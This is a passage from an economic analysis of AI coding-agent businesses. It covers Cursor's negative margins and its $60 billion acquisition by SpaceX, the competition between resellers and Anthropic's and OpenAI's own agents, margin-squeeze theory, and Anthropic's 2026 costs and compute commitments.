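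### Why flat monthly prices fail

At those prices, a $20 monthly subscription covers about 286 tasks with Composer 2.5 but only 13 with Opus 4.7. A programmer who gives Opus one task each working day costs the reseller more than $20 a month.

Suppose 100 people subscribe at $20 a month. Ninety of them use $10 worth of tokens each and the other ten use $200 worth each. The reseller takes in $2,000 and spends $2,900 on tokens. It could raise the price to $29, but then the light users would be paying nearly three times what their tokens cost. If half of them left, the reseller would need to charge the remaining subscribers about $45, which would drive out more light users. A single subscriber can also use many more tokens by running several agents at once, and Cursor has let its users run up to eight in parallel.

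GitHub Copilot cost individuals $10 a month when it went on sale in 2022. In 2023, The Wall Street Journal, citing an unnamed person, reported that Microsoft was losing an average of more than $20 a month per user, and up to $80 on some. If so, Microsoft was spending at least $3 for each dollar it took in. Microsoft could afford the losses. By November 2024, Copilot had annualized revenue of $400 million, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*.

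In 2025 GitHub limited how many requests a subscriber could make to the more expensive models, and charged 4 cents for each extra one. A request is a poor unit for pricing agents, because one instruction can lead to a task of two steps or 60. Four cents would cover less than 3% of a $1.47 task, though GitHub counted one request to the most expensive models as several. GitHub has since moved further towards charging by usage, most recently for its enterprise customers.

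Smaller sellers made similar changes. Replit, whose agent builds apps for people who may not know how to program, charged 25 cents each time the agent reached a checkpoint until 2025, when it began to vary the charge with the amount of work. Cognition cut the entry price of its agent, Devin, from $500 a month to $20 and charged for work by the unit.

Usage-based billing protects the seller's margin by passing the risk to the customer, who can't know in advance how many steps a task will take. In June 2025, Cursor replaced its monthly allowance of 500 requests with $20 worth of model use. Some customers ran up unexpected charges, and Cursor apologised and offered refunds. Usage-based billing also lets customers compare what they pay for tokens with the model maker's own price.

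### Cursor's revenue and losses

Four MIT students founded Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in 2022. Sulat's *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months* reports that the company's annualized revenue grew from $1 million in December 2023 to $100 million in January 2025, $1 billion that November and $2 billion in February 2026. No other company in this history grew nearly as fast. Borland, for example, took in at most $50 million over several years from half a million copies of Turbo Pascal.

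Cursor was selling model use for less than it cost. *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reported in August 2025 that the company's gross margin was negative, whereas software companies usually have gross margins of 70–80%. The biggest losses came from individual subscribers who used far more than they paid for, and much of the money Cursor lost on them went to Anthropic. Contracts with companies had much better margins because they combined a fee per person with charges based on use.

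Cursor's gross margin was still minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, according to The Information, so it had about $123 of direct costs for every $100 of revenue. Revenue that quarter was probably $300–400 million, which implies a shortfall of roughly $70–90 million. Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January, enough to cover losses of that size for years, but the losses could grow with sales. At $4 billion of annual revenue, the same margin would mean a shortfall of $920 million a year. Customers were paying less than it cost Cursor to serve them, and its investors were covering the difference.

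Accounting choices can make such a margin look better. The Information cites Cursor as an example of a start-up that records some of its model spending as marketing. A company might justify this for free users, whose tokens help attract paying customers. If a company with $100 of revenue and $123 of model costs moves $25 of those costs to marketing, its gross margin rises from minus 23% to 2%, but its total loss stays the same.

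Cursor's share of Anthropic's revenue is less certain. 鲍, in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, relays an employee's claim that Cursor once provided 40–50% of it. That seems too high for Anthropic as a whole. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion and Cursor's was about $100 million, so Cursor would have had to spend four or five times its own revenue on Claude. The employee may have meant only one part of Anthropic's business. Even a much smaller share would have made Cursor one of Anthropic's most important customers when Anthropic was starting to sell its own coding agent.

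### How Composer changed the margin

Cursor released its first Composer model in the autumn of 2025. In January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent meeting and told staff that the company had to build its own models, according to 鲍. The later Composer versions started from Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor says that more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May, was its own.

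The standard version of Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and the faster version cost three times as much. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that training the model only on code helped keep the cost down, since models that handle a wider range of work generally need more hardware.

Cursor could have stopped losing money on its direct costs by moving only part of its work from bought models to Composer. If all $123 of those costs came from bought models and Composer could do the same work for a fifth as much, Cursor would break even by moving about 23% of the work, since moving a share x would save 0.8 × x × $123. In practice, moving the heavy individual users would help most, because their bills were largest.

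By April 2026 Cursor's gross margin was slightly positive, which Sacra's *Cursor* attributes to Composer and to sending more work to cheaper models. Cursor made a profit on large companies but still not on individual subscribers.

Part of this improvement may only reflect costs moving to another line of the accounts. When a reseller buys tokens, part of the price funds the supplier's research, but the reseller records the full price as a direct cost. When it trains its own model, it records the training as research, which gross margin leaves out. Cursor's slightly positive gross margin therefore left it little or nothing to spend on training Composer.

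### What SpaceX bought for $60 billion

In April 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, announced that it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion later that year or pay $10 billion for their work together. The $10 billion was about three times what Cursor had raised from investors. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX x Cursor*, expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if Cursor could train a leading coding model on SpaceX's computers.

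SpaceX committed to buying Cursor in June and completed the all-stock purchase, with an implied value of $60 billion, on August 14. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, reports that SpaceX allocated about 391 million shares, roughly 3% of its total, to Cursor's owners. The $60 billion also included options and share awards that staff had not yet earned. According to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, SpaceX recorded a purchase price of $42.5 billion in its accounts, plus $23.4 billion in awards tied to employees' future work. The total of $65.9 billion exceeds the implied value, probably because SpaceX valued the shares differently in its accounts.

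Cursor's staff and investors were the clearest winners. The company had about 700 employees in June, so the awards for future work average about $33 million per employee, though the founders and early staff presumably hold far more than the rest. Investors including Google and Nvidia put in $2.3 billion in November 2025, at a valuation of $29.3 billion, and roughly doubled their money on paper in nine months. OpenAI's start-up fund had invested earlier, so it also gained from the sale, although the buyer is a bitter opponent of OpenAI.

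It is less clear that SpaceX's other shareholders gained. Ehsan reports that Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between the closing and September 30. That is a pace of about $4.6 billion a year, not far above the $4 billion that Sacra estimated for May, so growth had probably slowed after two years of doubling every few months. The $608 million was only 8% of the $7.56 billion in revenue from SpaceX's AI division that quarter. The division also makes money by leasing computers to customers that include Anthropic, as Gerut (2026) notes in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

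To earn 7% a year on its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, SpaceX would need $4.2 billion in annual profit from the company. Morgan Stanley forecast that Cursor could add $13 billion in revenue in 2027 (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). Cursor would need an operating margin of 32% to make $4.2 billion on that revenue, a higher margin than that of Cadence, which sells chip-design software.

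SpaceX therefore probably expects much of the return to come from better AI models. On the day the purchase closed, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Cursor's records can help the unit catch up because programming gives quick feedback. A test passes or fails, and a programmer keeps or deletes a suggested change. Sunil reports that SpaceX and Cursor trained the Grok 4.5 model on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data". Outsiders can't easily measure how much the data improved Grok, because the companies also changed other things about the model.

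### How well a reseller can defend itself

Many programmers liked Cursor because they could use whichever company's model was best at the time. Offering several models can also save a reseller money, since it can send routine work to a cheaper one. But if customers ask for Claude by name, the reseller has to buy it at Anthropic's price.

Suppliers can also withdraw their models. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* reported that OpenAI said in August it would end its contract with Cursor because of the company's sale to SpaceX. OpenAI reversed the decision on December 2, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Granda had warned that SpaceX might push Cursor's users towards Grok. SpaceX has renamed the product Grok Build, but for now the product still offers models from Anthropic, Google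 and OpenAI.

Usage data is a stronger defence in principle, because a newcomer has none. But large corporate buyers, which provide about 60% of Cursor's revenue, supply the least of it. According to Amplifying, Cursor doesn't store code or train on it when customers use privacy mode, which is on by default for companies on the enterprise plan. Most of the training data therefore probably comes from individual programmers, on whom Cursor was losing money. The data may have justified some of those losses.

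Contracts with companies have had better margins than individual subscriptions, and Cursor tried to win more of them. In late 2025 it spent 90 days adding activity logs, spending controls and restrictions on what agents may do. HFS Research, a consultancy, calls this the biggest trigger for Cursor's growth in early 2026, though better models and a larger sales team could also explain much of that growth. Still, a company that has approved an agent and built its security rules around it has a reason to keep using it.

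A customer has less reason to stay with a reseller as its bill grows. If a reseller adds 10% to the price of tokens, a customer that uses $500,000 worth a year could save $50,000 by buying directly from the model maker, which may not justify retraining its programmers. A customer that uses $20 million worth could save $2 million, and the model maker might also offer it a discount. A reseller can charge its largest customers a high markup only if its harness gets noticeably more work out of the same model.

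An in-house model avoids the supplier's markup, and Composer quickly helped Cursor, the most successful reseller, protect its margin. But any reseller can start from an open-weight model, and if several do, competition will force them to pass much of the saving on to customers. Improving such a model takes computing power, and Cursor said in April that a shortage had held back its training. Cursor (2026) gave access to the GPUs of SpaceX, itself a model maker, as the main benefit of the sale, saying they would allow it to build stronger models that cost less to run.

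Windsurf, a smaller competitor, was split up in 2025. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and paid about $2.4 billion, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. A few days later, Cognition bought the product and took over its customers. The Information has since described Cognition's growth as "booming" and its cash burn as high.

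## Model makers that sell their own coding agents

In February 2025 Anthropic, one of Cursor's main suppliers, released a preview of its own coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI released Codex that spring. Both companies still sell models to resellers, so companies such as Cognition now buy their most important input from competitors.

A model maker that owns the harness can train the model in it, and can fix either one when they work badly together. It also depends less on big resellers, which can move thousands of customers to another company's model by changing a default setting. Economists have another explanation for why suppliers enter their customers' markets, and it suggests that users can gain too.

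### Two profit margins on one product

Suppose customers buy q = 100 − p units of an agent's work at price p, and each unit costs the model maker 20 to produce. A reseller that pays w per unit earns (p − w) × (100 − p), which is highest when p is halfway between w and 100. The model maker can work this out in advance. It will sell (100 − w) / 2 units and earn

(w − 20) × (100 − w) / 2

which is highest when w is 60. The reseller then charges 80. A single firm that owned both the model and the agent would earn (p − 20) × (100 − p), and would charge only 60.

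| | Separate firms | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price to users | 80 | 60 |
| Units sold | 20 | 40 |
| Model maker's profit | 800 | 1,600 |
| Reseller's profit | 400 | none |
| Users' gain | 200 | 800 |

The separate firms would earn more in total if the reseller charged less. If the reseller cut its price from 80 to 79, it would sell one more unit, and the model maker would earn another 40. The reseller ignores that 40 because the model maker gets it. A firm that owned both businesses would count the 40 as its own profit, so it would cut the price to 60.

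The model maker gains 800 from replacing the reseller, but only 400 of that is new profit. The reseller used to earn the other 400, so a model maker may want to enter the market even when entry creates very little new profit.

A contract can also solve the problem. The model maker could sell tokens at cost and charge the reseller a fixed fee of 1,100. The reseller would then set a price of 60, earn 1,600 before the fee and keep 500. Both firms and their users would be better off. Competition among resellers works too, because it pushes the retail price down towards the wholesale price.

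The argument therefore applies only to a reseller with a substantial markup, and Cursor didn't have one at the start of 2026. Claude Code may have been a better product for some of Cursor's customers, but it didn't save them from paying margins to two companies.

### How a supplier can squeeze its customers

Now suppose the model maker sells its own agent at 60 and still charges resellers 60 for the model. A reseller with an equally good harness has nothing left to pay its programmers. If the model maker cuts its own price to 50, it sells 50 units and makes a profit of 1,500, 6% below its maximum. A reseller that matches the price loses 10 on every unit. Economists call this a margin squeeze. Users benefit from the low price, but the model maker could raise it once the resellers have left the market, and users would also lose whatever the resellers might have invented.

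A model maker may not want to drive resellers out of business. It already earns 40 on each unit it sells through a reseller at a wholesale price of 60. If users would pay 70 for a reseller's better harness, the model maker could raise the wholesale price to 65 and earn 45, so driving that reseller out would reduce its earnings.

But this is true only if the reseller continues to need the model. Cursor's users could easily switch from Claude to a competing model, including Cursor's own Composer. If Cursor is likely to stop buying Claude anyway, Anthropic gives up much less by driving it out of the market.

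### The growth of Claude Code and Codex

Only some of the published figures for the two agents come from the companies. 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) separates Anthropic's disclosures from estimates by TickerTrends, a data-tracking service. The user counts below come from OpenAI staff and internal data, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

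| Date in 2026 | Product | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Code | Run rate above $2.5 billion | Anthropic |
| June | Claude Code | Run rate above $14 billion | TickerTrends estimate |
| August 10 | Claude Code | Run rate of $15.1 billion | TickerTrends estimate |
| August 10 | Codex | Run rate of $8.8 billion | TickerTrends estimate |
| February | Codex | Under 1 million weekly users | OpenAI |
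| June 2 | Codex | Over 5 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| July 21 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | About 10 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| August | Codex and ChatGPT Work | About 20 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| October | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 40 million weekly users | 机器之心 |

TickerTrends extrapolated from Anthropic's February disclosure using its own data. It had no such disclosure for Codex, so it estimated OpenAI's revenue from business customers and assumed that 45% came from Codex. If the true share were 30%, the Codex figure would be $5.9 billion, and at 60% it would be $11.8 billion.

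The user counts became harder to interpret in July, when OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and began counting its users together with those of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. 字母榜 complained in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that OpenAI hadn't explained what counted as active use. Even in June, before this change, about a fifth of Codex users were analysts, marketers and other office workers.

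Claude Code's lead over Codex was shrinking by then. TickerTrends estimated that it had 2.4 times as much revenue as Codex in early July and 1.7 times as much five weeks later. Anthropic's total revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) considers this disappointing by the company's standards. He partly blames customers' dislike of several Opus models and says OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

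Many programmers stayed with Claude Code even as their bills rose. According to reporting by The Information on more than 200 companies, cited by 虎嗅网, the cost per Claude Code user more than doubled in the first half of 2026 while the number of active users tripled. People may have been giving the agent more work, so the higher cost doesn't prove that Anthropic was charging more for the same work.

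*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at $65 billion by the end of July, so Claude Code's estimated share was a little under a quarter. Anthropic also sells access to its models to companies, including Cursor, Cognition and GitHub. You and Bye think better coding agents may explain why revenue growth sped up in 2026. If so, Anthropic gained from other firms' agents as well as its own.

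### Who estimated the $34 billion market

By September 2026, companies were spending $34 billion a year on AI coding tools, according to *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending on AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Claude Code and Codex accounted for $24 billion of this, or 70%, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. Other sellers' revenue grew 2.9-fold to about $10 billion, but their share fell from nearly 80% to 30%.

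*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) explains that Menlo combined its own bottom-up market analysis with a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers who oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending. The polling company Morning Consult carried out the survey in September. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) describes the spending totals as worldwide run rates, so the American survey alone can't support them.

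Menlo owns part of Anthropic and says so in the report. Menlo doesn't seem to have invested in OpenAI. Its previous report (Menlo Ventures, 2025) put an asterisk, apparently marking companies it has invested in, beside Anthropic's name but not OpenAI's.

An investor in Anthropic benefits from a high estimate, but TickerTrends' August figures for the two agents also add up to about $24 billion. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than a third of the TickerTrends total depends on the assumed 45% share for Codex.

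Estimates of AI spending also depend on what they include. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach compares Menlo's earlier figure of $37 billion for 2025, which covered generative AI at American companies, with the consultancy Gartner's figure of $1.478 trillion, which covered all AI spending worldwide. Menlo's figure is 2.5% of Gartner's, and Dubach considers both correct for what they measure.

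*Leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by a16z, another venture capital firm, found instead that GitHub Copilot was still the leader in coding among large companies, 65% of which preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could. Both findings can be true if this one measures adoption and the other measures spending. Suppose a company pays $39 a month per person to give its 1,000 programmers Copilot, and 200 of them also use $500 worth of Claude Code each month. Copilot has five times as many users, but Claude Code takes in $100,000 a month to Copilot's $39,000.

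The 70% figure also understates model makers' share of the money, because many of the other sellers resell models they buy. If the other sellers spend half of their $10 billion on models, model makers receive another $5 billion, which raises their share to about 85% of the total, though some of that $5 billion goes to companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Subscriptions that cost less than the tokens

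Anthropic has sold Claude Code both by the token and through subscriptions at $20, $100 and $200 a month. Suppose a programmer on the $200 plan runs 20 tasks each working day, or 420 a month. At $1.47 per task, about what Opus 4.7 cost in Cursor's harness at list prices, the month's tokens would cost a reseller $617, so a reseller charging $200 would lose $417. If Anthropic can produce the tokens for a third of their list price, it would spend $206 and lose $6, which lighter users can easily cover.

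Forbes reported in March 2026 that, by Cursor's estimate, a $200 Claude Code subscription could provide about $5,000 worth of computing a month, up from $2,000 the year before. Cursor competes with Anthropic, so it had a reason to emphasise the subsidy. The estimate is also for the most a subscriber could use rather than typical use, and Cursor may have valued the computing at token prices rather than at Anthropic's own cost.

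Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic has made their subscriptions more generous. In July 2026 OpenAI suspended its five-hour usage limits, saying it wanted people to explore its new model. Within hours of OpenAI announcing that it had passed seven million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*.

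The surge strained OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI controlled how the model ran. It made the model more efficient to run, which gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity. It also cut the maximum conversation length from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. A company that resells another company's model can also shorten conversations, but it can't make the model more efficient to run.

### Windsurf and the supply of Claude

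In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Windsurf had to look for other companies to run Claude for it, and for a while it let users pay Anthropic directly for some models.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude because it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, which was planning to buy Windsurf, and because Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Windsurf regained access to Claude when Cognition bought it. Anthropic was still short of computing power then, so Windsurf's likely owner seems to have mattered more than the shortage.

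OpenAI reacted the same way to Cursor's sale to SpaceX, though it later changed its mind. In both cases the supplier objected to a rival model maker owning the reseller. Neither company cut off all the independent resellers that competed with its agent.

### Contract terms and outside harnesses

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its service to build a competing product or to train a competing model without permission. OpenAI bans using its models' output to develop competing models. A company can make a cheaper imitation of a model by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale through fake accounts. One was Moonshot AI, whose Kimi model was the starting point for Cursor's Composer.

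In August 2025, Anthropic, citing its terms, withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that comparing other companies' models with one's own is normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for such comparisons and for safety tests.

Taken literally, a ban on building competing products could cover almost any coding agent that runs on Claude. Anthropic still sells to many companies that make these agents, so they depend on it not enforcing the ban. This dependence could discourage them from training their own models, even if Anthropic never mentions the subject.

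A separate dispute concerns programmers who used their Claude subscriptions in other companies' harnesses. OpenCode, an open-source harness, let them do this by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Anthropic blocked the practice in January 2026. One of its engineers said outside harnesses broke its terms and produced unusual traffic without the normal diagnostic data, which made users' problems hard to investigate. In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover outside agents such as OpenClaw. It said it hadn't designed the plans for the way people used those tools and had to manage its limited capacity.

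Those users could still run Claude in any harness if they paid by the token, without the subscription discount. OpenAI, by contrast, let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode, which was an easy way to win over annoyed Claude customers.

Anthropic's cost argument is plausible. A harness that keeps changing the start of the conversation prevents the model maker from reusing stored text, which can make a subscriber several times more expensive to serve. This would justify a smaller allowance for that harness, but not a ban on one that reuses text as efficiently as Claude Code does.

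Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company says it offers customers "the same" building blocks it uses for its own applications. A company that resells Anthropic's models can have the same technology as Claude Code and still lose to it on price.

### Why labs bought Bun and Astral

Anthropic bought the company behind Bun, an open-source toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in December 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would buy Astral, whose popular open-source tools for Python include uv, which installs packages, and Ruff, which checks code for errors.

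Anthropic distributed Claude Code as a program built with Bun, so a fault in Bun could break Anthropic's most important product. Anthropic said buying Bun would make Claude Code faster and more reliable. Bun had no revenue and would eventually have needed some. OpenAI said its purchase of Astral would bring Astral's team into Codex and help the agent work more directly with the tools programmers already use. Both companies promised to keep the tools open source.

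The purchases protect the labs from the hold-up problem, which open source only partly solves. Anthropic could have copied Bun's code and maintained it alone, but without the people who knew it best. If Anthropic employs 20 engineers on Bun at $500,000 each per year, they would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of Claude Code's revenue when its run rate was $1 billion and less than 0.1% at $15 billion.

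Competing agents also use these tools. An owner could fix its own agent's problems first or design new features around that agent. Cutting competitors off would be harder, because the licences let anyone continue from the existing code, as Amazon did with Elastic's search engine. A free tool that worked noticeably better with its owner's agent would be more worrying than a change of licence, since users might see no reason to start a separate version.

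### What would show that a lab was excluding rivals

The most useful missing fact is how much an average subscriber costs the model maker. If a subscriber pays $100 a month and uses tokens that cost the model maker $50 but would cost a reseller $150, the model maker earns $50 a month, while an equally efficient reseller would lose $50.

American and European courts could treat this example differently. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company with no duty to supply its rivals doesn't break antitrust law just by leaving them too thin a margin, provided its own retail price isn't predatory. A $100 price for something that costs $50 isn't predatory. If the subscriber's tokens cost the model maker $130 instead, an American court would also have to ask whether the company could later recover its losses by raising prices. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the EU's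 Court of Justice held that it can be illegal in itself for a dominant company to squeeze its rivals' margins.

It could do so only if customers had few other suppliers. Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic's share of companies' spending on model access at 55%, up from 40% a year earlier, and OpenAI's at 31%. Those shares are high enough to worry about, but Codex's gains over the summer suggest that neither company could safely raise its prices alone.

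If a model maker cuts supply because it is short of computing power, it should make similar cuts for customers with similar contracts, whoever owns them and whether or not they train their own models. Windsurf's experience doesn't fit that pattern well. It does fit a refusal to help a rival model maker, which is a narrower aim than driving independent agents out of the market. A stronger sign of exclusion would be a model maker charging a reseller more, or giving it slower access to new models, soon after the reseller released a model of its own.

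The independent sellers' growth to $10 billion is evidence against the claim that the labs have already shut them out. That growth is less reassuring if it came from selling below cost, as Cursor did for a time, because investors may not keep funding the losses. The better test is whether resellers paying the full token price can make money on new customers while the labs' subscriptions stay as generous as they were in July.

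## What model makers keep after paying for compute and facing cheaper rivals

Model makers rent or buy compute, the chips and data centres that train and run their models. In the quarter to June 2026, compute cost Anthropic $48 of every $100 in revenue. Staff, marketing and other expenses took about $44, which left an operating profit of $8. It was Anthropic's only profitable quarter in the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

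### Anthropic's costs in 2026

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. At the start of 2025, the company was spending $251 on compute for every $100 of revenue.

The table gives its 2026 results in billions of dollars, using figures from Sacra's *Anthropic* and Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The first-quarter costs are the half-year totals minus second-quarter costs.

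| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Compute per $100 of revenue | $72 | $48 | $58 |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term compute costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts. If the same capacity had cost $3.5 billion under long-term contracts, the quarter's compute would have cost $49 per $100 of revenue, almost the same as in the spring. But the problem could easily return, because a company buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its plans. Suppliers can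 therefore charge the most when the company's sales are growing fastest.

Employees received a large part of the other costs. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of pay in shares in the first half of 2026, or about $415,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 staff. The company publishes an adjusted operating margin that excludes this pay and the charitable charges. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Shares given to staff reduce everyone else's stake, so investors keep less than the adjusted margin suggests.

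### What the 85% margin leaves out

Anthropic's cost of revenue, which covers serving customers, was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15% of revenue, according to *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That left a gross margin of 85%, the same figure as in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

Anthropic's whole compute bill for those six months was $8.95 billion, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The 85% therefore leaves out at least $6.5 billion of compute, nearly three quarters of the total. Most of that $6.5 billion presumably went on research and training new models. Anthropic also spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. Judging by the name, this category probably includes the fees that cloud marketplaces keep. If so, the 85% leaves out those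 fees too.

Gross margin is still useful for judging whether Anthropic gains from serving one more customer, and it makes the company's subscriptions look less reckless. The programmer in the earlier example, whose $200 subscription covered tokens with a list price of $617, would cost Anthropic about $93 to serve if serving costs 15% of the list price. But that 15% is an average across everything Anthropic sells, and the share may be higher for coding.

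The margin is a much weaker guide to whether Anthropic can make a lasting profit, because the company can't stop developing models without losing customers to its rivals. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) used compute data to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That is far below 85% but fairly close to the 52% of revenue that Anthropic had left after paying for all its compute.

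### Why the net loss was so much larger

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.3 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. As in the first half, most of the net loss, about $94 billion, came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $100 million for a note that converts into 1% of a $10 billion company, and the company's value triples, that 1% is worth $300 million. The company has to record the extra $200 million as an expense without paying anyone. Anthropic's reported results therefore got worse as investors became more optimistic about it.

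The noteholders gained what Anthropic recorded as a loss. Amazon raised the value of its holdings in private companies by $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of its stake in Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Such gains leave other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months. Some of that may only reflect timing, since Anthropic said that when customers paid and when bills fell due had helped its cash flow in the first half.

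### What cloud and chip companies earn

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, own shares in it and resell its models. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, calls the big cloud companies "huge winners" because they earn from both compute and platform fees. If a cloud company keeps $10 of a $100 marketplace sale and rents Anthropic $48 of compute, it receives $58 of the customer's money, from which it has to pay for the data centre.

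Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully, so chip designers receive much of the cloud companies' revenue. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia made an operating profit of $36 billion on revenue of $57 billion, a margin of 63%. At that margin, if $30 of Anthropic's $48 eventually paid for Nvidia chips, Nvidia would make a profit of about $19, more than twice Anthropic's $8. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon.

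SpaceX also earns money from Anthropic, even though it sells rival models and owns Cursor. Fried reports that Anthropic could pay SpaceX as much as $3.1 billion a month for compute, or $37 billion a year, about eight times Cursor's annualized sales after the takeover.

OpenAI's finances were much worse in 2025 than Anthropic's in 2026. According to figures that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft, also an investor in OpenAI, received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total costs. Microsoft's share of total costs was around $17 billion, so OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $130 for every $100 of revenue.

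The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because the two companies' accounts cover different years. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $172 on compute for every $100 of revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue has also tripled since August 2025, which could have improved its margins in the same way.

Suppliers have taken on some risk in return for their share. A financing company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has borrowed about $35 billion, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of that. If Anthropic couldn't pay its rent, Broadcom might have to pay the lenders.

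### Compute bills until 2045

When the prospectus came out in October, outsiders had to work out Anthropic's future compute bills by adding up individual deals. Lorica estimated nearly $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure.

About half of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest by 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Around $214 billion is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. For instance, either side can leave the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice. The other $682 billion, about three quarters of the total, is harder to escape. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

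Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, or about $1.50 for every $100 of its own commitments. Usage-based charges provide nearly 80% of its revenue, and many customers can cut their spending with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, giving up some margin to make its income more predictable.

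The payments due in the year to September 2027 total $69.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter. To keep compute at $48 per $100 of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $145 billion that year, a little over twice its third-quarter pace. The calculation is rough because some payments may cover equipment that lasts for years. Anthropic could plausibly reach that figure, since its third-quarter revenue was 12 times its level a year earlier. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so one disappointing year wouldn't bankrupt it.

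### How quickly a model loses its value

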